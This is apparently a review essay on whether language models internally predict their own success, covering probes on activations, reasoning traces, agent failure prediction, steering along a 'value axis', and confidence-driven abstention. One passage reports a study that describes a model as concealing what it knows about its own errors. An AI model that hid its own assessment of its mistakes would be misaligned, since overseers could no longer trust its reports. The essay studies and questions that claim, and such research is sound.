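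Besides difficulty and dates, a probe can pick up a question's subject. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts failure on questions about Abraham Lincoln because the model is weak on history, although the model knows about Lincoln. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models had to write conclusions from a set of premises, a baseline using simple features, such as the number of premises and the prompt's length, predicted success on new data better than every pre-answer probe.

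### Whether anything specific to the model remains

Kadavath and colleagues had already raised the objection in 2022 that such predictions might reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what the particular model knows. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had identical architecture but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 on A's questions and 0.477 on its own. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

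*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's own activations predict its success better than other models' activations do. The study gave the same questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The models' successes and failures matched about 80% of the time on factual questions and about 75% of the time in mathematics, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the others' fairly well.

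Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes on only the questions where the models' results differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the improvement closed about 5% of the gap between the best alternative's AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it depended on whether the model retrieved a particular fact. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the AUROC advantage was 0.022 and 0.015 on two factual datasets and zero on a third.

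In mathematics, other models' activations predicted a model's success at least as well as its own activations did. This negative result is stronger because the test favours a model's own activations. When two models' results differ, any signal in the other model's activations about that other model's success would lead to the wrong prediction.

The second condition on an expectancy therefore has modest support for factual questions and little for mathematics. This difference is plausible because whether a model knows which country a city is in depends on what it memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem, at least for models of similar ability. But Ashuach and colleagues only tested for correlation, and their probes may have missed some of the signal.

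### Why longer reasoning should weaken an early forecast

By the last token of a trivia question, a model may already have retrieved most of the answer, so a probe there can detect how well the retrieval went. With a competition problem, nearly all the work is still to come. The model will choose thousands of tokens, some at random, and may make and correct mistakes, so its activations at the start can't contain the results. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found something similar in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so low confidence partway through predicted failure poorly.

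There is also a statistical reason. The best possible forecast before the first token is V(q), the model's success rate on question q. The variance in outcomes r splits into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(V(q)) + E[V(q)(1 − V(q))]

Var(V(q)) comes from differences between questions and is predictable at the start. The other term comes from chance within each question, which no early forecast can remove. In the invented example, the model succeeds on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and differences between questions account for 0.1225 of a total variance of 0.2475, or about half. If longer reasoning raised the success rate on hard questions to 70% and left the easy ones at 90%, overall accuracy would rise from 55% to 80%, but differences between questions would account for only 0.01 of 0.16, or about 6%. The AUROC of a forecaster that gives every question its exact success rate would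 fall from 0.85 to 0.66.

A falling AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents its chance of success. Higher accuracy could explain the fall on the AMC problems, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points. But GPT-OSS-20B became more accurate on MATH without its success becoming harder to predict, perhaps because its remaining failures were on problems it consistently failed.

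### Forecasts for agents

Agents that repair software often work for dozens of steps, which makes an early forecast more useful but also more difficult. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested an existing failure predictor on tasks that a 480-billion-parameter coding model had attempted. Before the agent had done anything, the predictor reached an AUROC of up to 0.72. Since the predictor had seen only the task, this figure measures how well it distinguished hard tasks from easy ones.

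Difficulty seems largely shared between agents too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two open models that had each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times, and the models' success rates per task correlated at 0.86. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that a difficulty score for each software problem reached an AUROC of 0.92 without using any information from the agent's attempt. Predictors that used the attempt reached only 0.62 to 0.63, and adding them to the difficulty score and the model's identity did not improve the predictions.

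*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. Its probes read the activations of small agents, with up to 7 billion parameters, at the end of the first action in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. They predicted failure well before the agents' visible behaviour showed much sign of it. Using the probes to stop unpromising attempts cut the text that one agent generated in the crafting game by 60%, with a target of keeping 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

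Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not find the same early advantage in software agents. After one turn, a baseline that used only the length of the text so far and the number of turns beat the best activation probe by 0.071 AUROC. The agents and tasks differed, so both results may be right. But Ruan and colleagues' crafting game had only 100 tasks with eight attempts at each, and they scored attempts at different tasks together. Their probes may have succeeded largely by detecting which tasks were too hard for the agent, though that would still be a good reason to stop early.

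## Predictions of success in the middle of a reasoning chain

Before a reasoning model starts to write, a probe mostly detects how hard the question is. Partway through a trace, the model's activations also reflect the work so far, so a probe might distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question. At that point, a probe could predict three things that are easy to confuse: whether an answer the model has already written is right, whether the attempt will end in a correct answer, and how much of the trace is complete.

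Suppose a model has written 3,000 tokens and concluded that x = 12, which is wrong. If it would fix the mistake in six out of ten continuations, the continuation value is 0.6. If it will write another 1,000 tokens, the trace is 75% complete. Perfect predictors of the current answer's correctness, the continuation value and the fraction completed would output 0, 0.6 and 0.75. Only the continuation value is an expectation about how the attempt will end.

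### Checking an answer the model has already written

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces into chunks, starting a new chunk at any paragraph with a phrase that signals another attempt, such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another language model found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the true one. A probe then estimated the probability that the chunk's answer was correct from the last layer's activations at the chunk's final token.

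The tests covered six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using three mathematics datasets and KnowLogic, a dataset of multiple-choice logic questions. AUROCs were generally above 0.7, though one model reached only 0.67 on KnowLogic. A 32-billion-parameter model reached more than 0.9 on AIME problems, but that figure is based on 104 chunks from only 25 traces. Calibration error was at most 0.1 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest was 0.14.

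The table shows the AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter model when the probe moved to a dataset it had not trained on.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, but so did the probe trained on logic. The logic probe ranked mathematical answers fairly well, but its probabilities were far off, with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31. The mathematics probes also had calibration errors of 0.25 or more on AIME. One likely reason is that about three-quarters of this model's chunks were correct on the easier mathematics sets, but only 35% were correct on AIME.

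Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early. On MATH, they ended each trace at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85. This cut the text by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, the text was 19% shorter and accuracy did not drop. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar amount of text.

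These results don't show that the probe distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same problem. A probe that only detected easy problems would also beat a fixed rule, by stopping early on those and letting the hard ones run. The AUROCs have the same limitation because they pool chunks from different problems.

### Forecasts before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues tested whether correctness can be predicted before the answer appears by training a probe on earlier paragraphs of each chunk. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of the chunks were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. But the AUROC also rose as the answer approached. The probe predicted whether the next answer in the trace would be correct, and the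 model might still have abandoned that answer.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) instead predicted whether the final answer would be correct. They tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of mathematics problem, selected so that half of the attempts were correct. They trained separate probes on the model's activations before it began to write and after each tenth of its output. For comparison, they trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the same words. The table gives the accuracy of each method, where chance is 50%.

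| Model and problems | Activations: start | Halfway | End | BERT: start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral, AQuA (algebra) | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 60.1% | 63.7% | 71.8% |
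| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 68.5% |

Reading half of the solution improved the forecast by at most 2.4 points. The largest improvement was for Mistral on AQuA, where forecast accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2% over the last tenth of the text, which contained the answer. Mistral's wrong solutions also often ended with a statement that the question or the answer options contained a mistake, which probably helped BERT too.

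The design of Afzal and colleagues' experiment makes the flat results less surprising. They used greedy decoding, so the prompt determined the whole solution and the true probability of success was 0 or 1 from the start. They also used only one attempt per problem, so a probe could do equally well throughout by keeping the same estimate of difficulty. Finally, they chose the layer that gave the best forecast at the start, which favours the early results.

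A probe can predict whether a model will succeed well before the model can reliably give its eventual answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama partway through Olympiad solutions and asked for an answer at once. After 30% of a solution, the interrupted answer matched the eventual one in only 21 of 100 cases, but the probe's accuracy in predicting success was already 73.8%, close to its final level. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for arithmetic. A probe may decode the eventual answer early in a trace, but the answer the model itself favoured usually became stably correct only near the end.

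Early text can still help predict success, because reasoning that starts well tends to end well. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a trace already resembled the final conclusion, and that models were less able to recover from a bad first step than people assume. David (2025) found in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that success was highly predictable after only a few tokens of reasoning.

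David also found that predictions for harder questions got worse later in the trace, and attributed this to selection. A probe on the 4,000th token can only use traces at least that long, and those are mostly attempts at hard problems. This selection can lower the AUROC without any change inside the model. In the previous section's example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a score based only on difficulty had an AUROC of about 0.85. If 40 of the easy attempts finish early, and they succeed at the usual rate for easy questions, the same score has an AUROC of about 0.72 on the remaining 60.

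### Answers that appear before the cut

A probe is forecasting success only if the text it reads doesn't already contain the answer. This is hard to guarantee with reasoning models. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step at which each trace contained the correct answer, which was typically well before the end.

Kirin found the same problem in an experiment meant to rule it out. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions, which gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin cut each attempt at the line for the final answer and trained a probe on what came before. The probe's AUROC was 0.763 on 680 questions, compared with 0.652 for a baseline that used length and token confidence (the probabilities the model gave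 to the tokens it picked).

Kirin later checked 1,557 of these attempts and found that 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The model would conclude "the statement is True" in its reasoning and then repeat this on the answer line. In those cases the probe's output could reflect whether a stated conclusion was correct, so the result can't count as a forecast.

On GSM8K, Kirin cut each solution at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This was meant to prevent leakage but made it worse. A wrong solution may never contain the correct number, so it would run on to the answer line, while a correct solution ended sooner. The position of the cut therefore carried information about whether the solution was correct.

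Kirin then ran a stricter test on new logic questions. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of each attempt, and Kirin excluded attempts in which a detector found an answer within those tokens. Kirin chose this length without looking at the results, by taking the longest cut at which at least three-quarters of the training attempts had not yet stated an answer. On the 412 remaining test attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Only 45 of these attempts were wrong, so the estimate is rough, but the probe also outperformed token confidence at every cut from 16 to 96 tokens.

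Difficulty explained much of the result. The prompt's length and the number of rule applications needed for the proof alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin repeated the experiment on 1,164 harder questions with a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including which option was correct. The baseline reached 0.681 and the activations reached 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

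### Two attempts at the same question

Once the model has started to write, researchers can control for question difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question. Kirin's second set of questions yielded 73 such pairs in the test data. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of them (95% interval: 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So after 48 tokens, the activations contained some information about whether that particular attempt would succeed.

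The probe seems to have detected something like how early an attempt gives its final answer. In 78% of all 237 pairs, including those from the training questions, the wrong attempt answered sooner than the correct one. Kirin scored every attempt with a probe that had not been trained on that attempt's question. The probe picked the correct attempt in 76% of the pairs where the wrong attempt finished first, and in 52% of the others. The signal still predicts success, but it may depend on a habit of one model on one kind of question.

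The text contained the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, given the same 48 tokens, picked the correct attempt in 75% of the 73 pairs. DeBERTa, a stronger text classifier that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, picked it in 72%. On the first set of questions, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.770, about the same as the probe's. But when Kirin labelled attempts by the first final answer they gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

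After the first step of a mathematics solution, the probe in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. The probe's result comes from 89 traces and has a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.84. Yuan, Su and colleagues describe the gap as the model concealing what it knows. But their text classifier also used word frequencies, and a stronger classifier might have closed much of the gap, as DeBERTa did in Kirin's first test.

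If another model can predict success equally well from the text, the activations may carry the signal only because they encode the text. A probe's accuracy is then weak evidence of a separate assessment inside the model. The model could still expect to succeed or fail, just as a person can come to expect failure by noticing how a draft is going, even if another reader might expect the same.

Within-question results from other models and tasks are mixed. Kirin's probe scored the correct attempt higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of the Ouro model. Both intervals include 50%, which is chance level. Yuan and colleagues had each model attempt 50 problems five times, then compared probe scores on the 13 to 24 problems where the model had both succeeded and failed. In four ordinary language models, wrong solutions got higher error scores on average, by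 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In a reasoning model, correct solutions got higher error scores on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Final labels and continuation values

Researchers usually train these probes by labeling every step of a trace "correct" if the trace ended correctly and "incorrect" otherwise. Suppose two attempts each reach a state with a continuation value of 0.75, and then one succeeds and the other fails because of a sign error. The two states get labels of 1 and 0, although both had the same chance of success.

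Such labels average out with enough data, but with limited data a probe can do well by other means, such as recognizing hard problems. In the extreme case, it could output the problem's initial success rate at every step and still predict final labels quite well across problems, but its estimate would never fall when an attempt started to go wrong. A prediction error can occur partway through a trace only if the estimate changes with the continuation value.

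Subhnil and colleagues examined this difference in failed attempts by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran rollouts from about every second step, usually eight at a time. For each step they then computed the best value that the trace reached from that point onwards:

V*ₜ = max V(sₖ) over all steps k ≥ t

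They treated a trace as unrecoverable once V* was 0.1 or less. Here is an invented trace with eight rollouts at each step, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of rollouts | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| V* | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Step 3 is the fatal step. Every rollout from step 1 also failed, but the trace was still recoverable at that point, because it later reached a state from which three of eight rollouts succeeded.

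Subhnil and colleagues call a failed trace a *capability gap* if it was unrecoverable from step 0 and a *near miss* if it stayed recoverable at every step they checked. In the remaining failures, like the one in the table, a single step made the trace unrecoverable. Of about 23,000 failed traces from the smaller model, 55% were capability gaps, 39% were made unrecoverable by a single step, and 5% were near misses.

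Subhnil and colleagues trained their main probe on the activations at each step, using final labels. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The researchers had decided in advance that an advantage of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe used information in the activations, so the probe failed this test.

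The probe was also well calibrated overall, but it missed most failures. The table shows how often the probe, at the final step, gave a failed trace at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type of failure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Spoiled by one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe was therefore most likely to be wrong about traces that had no real chance left. If it had tracked the continuation value, it would have scored the near misses higher. The probe may have made this error because a model that has settled on a wrong answer has activations much like those of a model that has settled on a right one, while a near miss still contains signs of doubt. The pattern also depends on the probe, since a second probe on the same layers, described in the first section, scored the near misses above the spoiled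 traces. That probe was trained on rollout success rates for failed traces, but its design differed in other ways too.

There was some evidence that the main probe's estimate changed with events in the reasoning chain. In the larger model, the predicted chance of success was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions. The smaller model showed no clear difference, but that comparison used only about a tenth as many traces.

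### Finding the step that spoiled a trace

If activations tracked the continuation value closely, the fatal step should be detectable as the point where the value drops sharply. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a rule that used only the length of the trace. The rule always guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the trace, because fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

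On the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically to find that step scored 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model, the only probe tested was trained on rollout success rates, and it scored 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule. This kind of probe also estimated those rates poorly. On average, its estimates were further off than a constant guess of zero would have been.

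Fatal steps are hard to detect partly because a step counts as fatal only if the trace never recovers, and a probe applied to the trace up to that step has no access to the later steps. This doesn't explain why the probe trained to find the fatal step failed, because its input was whole traces.

Noisy labels are a better explanation. Subhnil and colleagues located each fatal step using 4 to 16 rollouts per point, and when they labelled 815 of the traces twice with different numbers of rollouts, the type of failure changed for 84 of them. Their software also read the final step at the wrong position in about half of the traces. Averaging five of the probes trained to find the fatal step beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. The activations may therefore contain more information about the fatal step than any single probe recovered.

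### How far along the trace is

Activations also carry some information about progress, so a probe that appears to detect success could be detecting progress instead. Long solutions fail more often than short ones, so information about a trace's length helps predict whether it will succeed. On GSM8K, Kirin found that length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.687, although some of this is probably due to a limit that cut off long answers.

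Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, defined progress as the number of tokens written so far divided by the number in the finished reasoning trace. They divided traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time in three small reasoning models, compared with 10% for random guessing. On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any in the training data, the best results fell to between 14% and 25%.

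Much of the probes' accuracy could come from counting tokens. On new problems, the best probes were off by an average of 15.7 percentage points for one model and 19.2 for another. Dividing the number of tokens so far by the average length of a finished trace gave average errors of 18.5 and 23.7 points for the same models.

Progress is also partly undetermined, because the same unfinished trace can continue for a short or a long time. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 unfinished traces per model. The progress values implied by these continuations differed from their average by 2.7 percentage points in the largest model and 6.5 in the smallest. These differences were much smaller than the probes' errors, so the probes had room to improve. Even a perfect estimate of progress would not show whether the answer will be right, because a model can be 90%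 of the way through a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

### From detecting trouble to fixing it

Reliably predicting success partway through an attempt would be useful if it allowed the model to recover. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a "student" model partway through a mathematics problem and had it write a question for a "teacher", usually the same model. Before the teacher replied, a probe used the student's activations from just before and just after the question to predict the share of rollouts that would succeed. The probe was more accurate with both sets of activations than with either alone, so writing the question changed the activations in a way that helped to predict success.

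The probe's Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and result, ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. Lower is better, but the scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded. For example, if a model is right 86% of the time, always predicting an 86% chance of success gives a score of 0.12.

Luo and colleagues then let the student ask its question only when the probe and a separate process reward model both indicated trouble. The student had been getting about half of the selected cases wrong, compared with less than a quarter of cases overall. But the teacher's answers raised accuracy across the selected cases by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 19 points when all five of the student's original attempts had been wrong, but fell by 14 points when all five had been right, and there were many more cases of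 the second kind.

Kirin tried seven uses for the signal in Ouro-RLTT and had most success with finished answers. When the model could decline to answer 30% of the time, using a probe to choose which answers to keep raised accuracy on the rest from 88.4% to 92.6%. However, this probe had access to everything up to the answer line. A stricter probe, limited to the first 48 tokens, gave no measurable improvement when added to a measure of how far four finished attempts agreed. When Kirin used a probe to pick one of four finished answers, it chose correctly on 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length chose correctly on 35.

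The probe could also help decide which attempts to continue. Kirin started six attempts at each question, kept the two that scored highest after 80 tokens, and used the probe to choose between the finished answers. This gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, better than 95% of random choices about which attempts to keep. Finishing three attempts and using the probe to choose among them gave 40.6%, but the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

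None of Kirin's attempts to make the model produce better answers worked. Steering along probe-derived directions had no consistent effect. In a test on only four tasks, branching off from slightly altered activations found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary attempts. Extra passes through the layers helped the model, but giving them to the questions a probe rated as harder was no better than assigning them at random. Kirin also trained a small add-on to the model so that pushing the activations in a chosen direction would be associated with correct answers. The push then changed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

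These were small experiments on one model, so they don't show that the signal is useless for improving answers. Kirin's best guess is that the model's training never linked the directions in which one can push its activations to the outcomes a probe predicts, and that only further training could create that link.

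## Whether the model uses its own success signal

A model uses a success signal if the signal influences what the model does next, which is the third condition for an expectancy. Probing can't test for that influence, but steering and ablation can show whether a pattern in the activations has effects. It is harder to show that the pattern has those effects because it represents the chance of success.

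### Agents that choose the worse action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between what a probe could decode from a model and what the model did. Three open models had to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid while seeing only the four neighbouring cells. The smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 13% of the maps and went back and forth between the same moves at some point in 81% of its attempts.

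A linear probe ranked the four possible moves by the shortest remaining path, given what the agent had seen so far. In 58% of situations, the probe put the best move first and the 7-billion-parameter model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller but still large, at 34%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled with the right answer, and it may have done some of the evaluation itself. But an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the model acts on the information the probe detects.

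Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. This is weaker evidence against use than it seems, because the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the quantity changes. Suppose two coordinates depend on a value v and an unrelated quantity n:

h₁ = v + n, h₂ = n

The best readout of v is h₁ − h₂, so a probe's direction is (1, −1). But a rise in v changes only h₁, so it moves the activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers h₂, which later layers may process as a change in n.

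Luo and colleagues therefore estimated how activations change when the values of the available actions differ, and steered with that change instead. This shifted the agents' preferences more reliably, especially in late layers. When the probe chose which move to favour at each step, steering raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 test maps. The improvement doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the values, since the experimenters connected them to the choice of move. But it suggests that Kirin may have failed to steer along probe-derived directions partly because they were the wrong directions.

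Steering results also need to be checked when the steering works. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. They required the Paris direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about, say, Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither. They also scaled each push to the length of the activation vector, because the same raw push moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model. Stronger pushes worked better up to a point, after which the output deteriorated. By these standards, a direction for expected success should have effects that neither a random direction nor a direction for something similar, such as an assertive tone, has.

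### How the value axis was built

The value axis is a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that Jiang and colleagues designed to measure whether the model is "on the right track". They derived it from a guessing game in which a player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph, and the criterion stays the same throughout a game.

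Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games, using 50 criteria. In each game, the player guessed wrongly until a randomly chosen paragraph and correctly from then on, which let the researchers control when the discovery happened. They then ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B, which had not played the games itself, and recorded its activations.

The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. If the criterion is a dash and the player writes "The shop closes at six – come early", the researchers average the activations over the words after the dash and subtract the average over the words before it. The axis is the mean of these differences across all the games:

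v = average over games of (μ_after − μ_before)

A text's score is the average cosine similarity between its tokens' activations and this axis. On 25 new criteria, the axis at layers 21 and 22 separated words after the decisive token from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

That figure is only limited evidence that the axis represents expected success. A direction that only tracked position could also score well, because the words after the dash always come later in the paragraph, on new criteria as well as old ones. The player has also just stated the right criterion in its reasoning, so its chance of success is already high before it writes the dash. The axis may therefore partly represent that a requirement has been met, rather than an expectation that it will be.

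Jiang and colleagues also looked at which tokens the axis makes more likely. They describe many of the top 30 as positive encouragement, including Chinese phrases for "figure out a way" and "bonus points". But the top two mean "other problems" and "omission".

### What the axis correlates with

The axis also predicts the model's stated confidence outside the game. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 455 AIME questions and then asked it whether it thought each answer was correct, sampling 100 replies. The activations just before the reply separated answers the model mostly endorsed from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. Because a model can be confident in wrong answers, this result alone doesn't show that the axis is a success signal.

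Attempts that contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck" scored lower on average than attempts of similar length without one. Hard questions could explain this, since they probably cause more backtracking. The score also fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Question difficulty can't explain that fall, because it occurred within a single attempt. But the model uses the activations just before "Wait" to predict that word, so some of the fall may reflect the decision to backtrack rather than an estimate that led to it.

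The researchers also compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with corrupted versions. Correct code scored higher on the axis, on average, for every kind of corruption. The difference was 1.05 standard deviations for shuffled lines and 0.69 for variable names replaced with single letters, and it was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors. An estimate of success should drop more for bugs, which break the code, than for single-letter names, which only make it harder to read. The axis seems to respond partly to how orderly the code looks.

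Among about 57,000 ordinary prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, the highest-scoring ones tended to ask for specific information from a supplied text in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring ones included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Qwen3-8B can presumably write such a synopsis, so the axis may track how clearly a request defines success as well as how likely success is. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, showed almost no such pattern.

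### Steering along the value axis

The main evidence that the axis affects behaviour comes from steering. Steering Qwen3-8B towards high value made it backtrack less and made it more likely to say that an unfinished AIME attempt would reach the right answer. It also made the model less likely to say "yes" when asked whether the answer would be incorrect, so the steering wasn't just making it agreeable.

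On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and fewer type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of data a function takes. Steering towards low value produced long, rambling comments. In one example, the high-value solution used the same algorithm as the unsteered one but left out the type hints. Versions of the axis from several later layers had similar effects.

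Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly one small model and that the value axis may partly reflect how they built it. A second axis, built differently from the same games, did behave differently. They built it by contrasting the paragraph that earned the player's first +1 with the paragraph after it. When the model had to choose an item from a list, pushing its activations for an item's name in the prompt along this second axis raised the rate at which it picked that item from 37.7% to 44.1%. Pushing along the value axis had no such effect. They suggest that the second axis tracks how good something is, while the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course. They also found that training the model to prefer a word raised that word's score on the value axis.

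No independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed critique of the value axis. The closest support is a "functional welfare axis" that other researchers found by training models with reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues point out that steering along this axis also affects backtracking and stated confidence.

### An estimate of success or a confident manner

Steering along the value axis may change the model's expectation of success, or it may only change how assertive the model sounds. All the effects fit both explanations, since either change might lead the model to explain less, backtrack less and deny that it is wrong. Reversing the question doesn't distinguish between them, because an assertive model would also reject the suggestion that its answer was incorrect.

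Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered whether Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered multiple-choice questions or abstained. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference in average activations between the two sets couldn't be due to correctness.

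On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push and fell to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push, as expected if the model was attempting questions it would otherwise have avoided.

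The push could have raised the model's confidence or lowered the confidence the model required before answering. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate variables. They attributed 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule.

This split is hard to interpret because the measure of changed confidence was the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Since the model always chose the most probable option, it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The analysis therefore shows mostly that steering changed the choice by changing the probabilities that determine it. It doesn't show that the model came to rate its answer as more likely to be right.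 The activations just before the answer also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

Another of their experiments is closer to what Tolman's account of expectancy requires. They told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the model's confidence, which they had measured earlier from its answer probabilities, had about equally strong effects on whether it abstained. Once confidence was accounted for, question difficulty had almost no effect. So at the same level of confidence, the model made different choices depending on the threshold it was given. This evidence is correlational, though, and the confidence measure came from the model's output probabilities rather than from a signal located in its activations.

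A betting experiment could separate an estimate from a manner. Suppose a model has drafted an answer and can either submit it, for 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or take a certain payment of c points. If it puts its chance of being right at p, submitting is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so it should submit whenever p is greater than c. By varying c, an experimenter can find where the model switches. If steering raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, the switching point should move from 0.5 to 0.7. If steering changes only the model's tone, the switching point should stay where it was.

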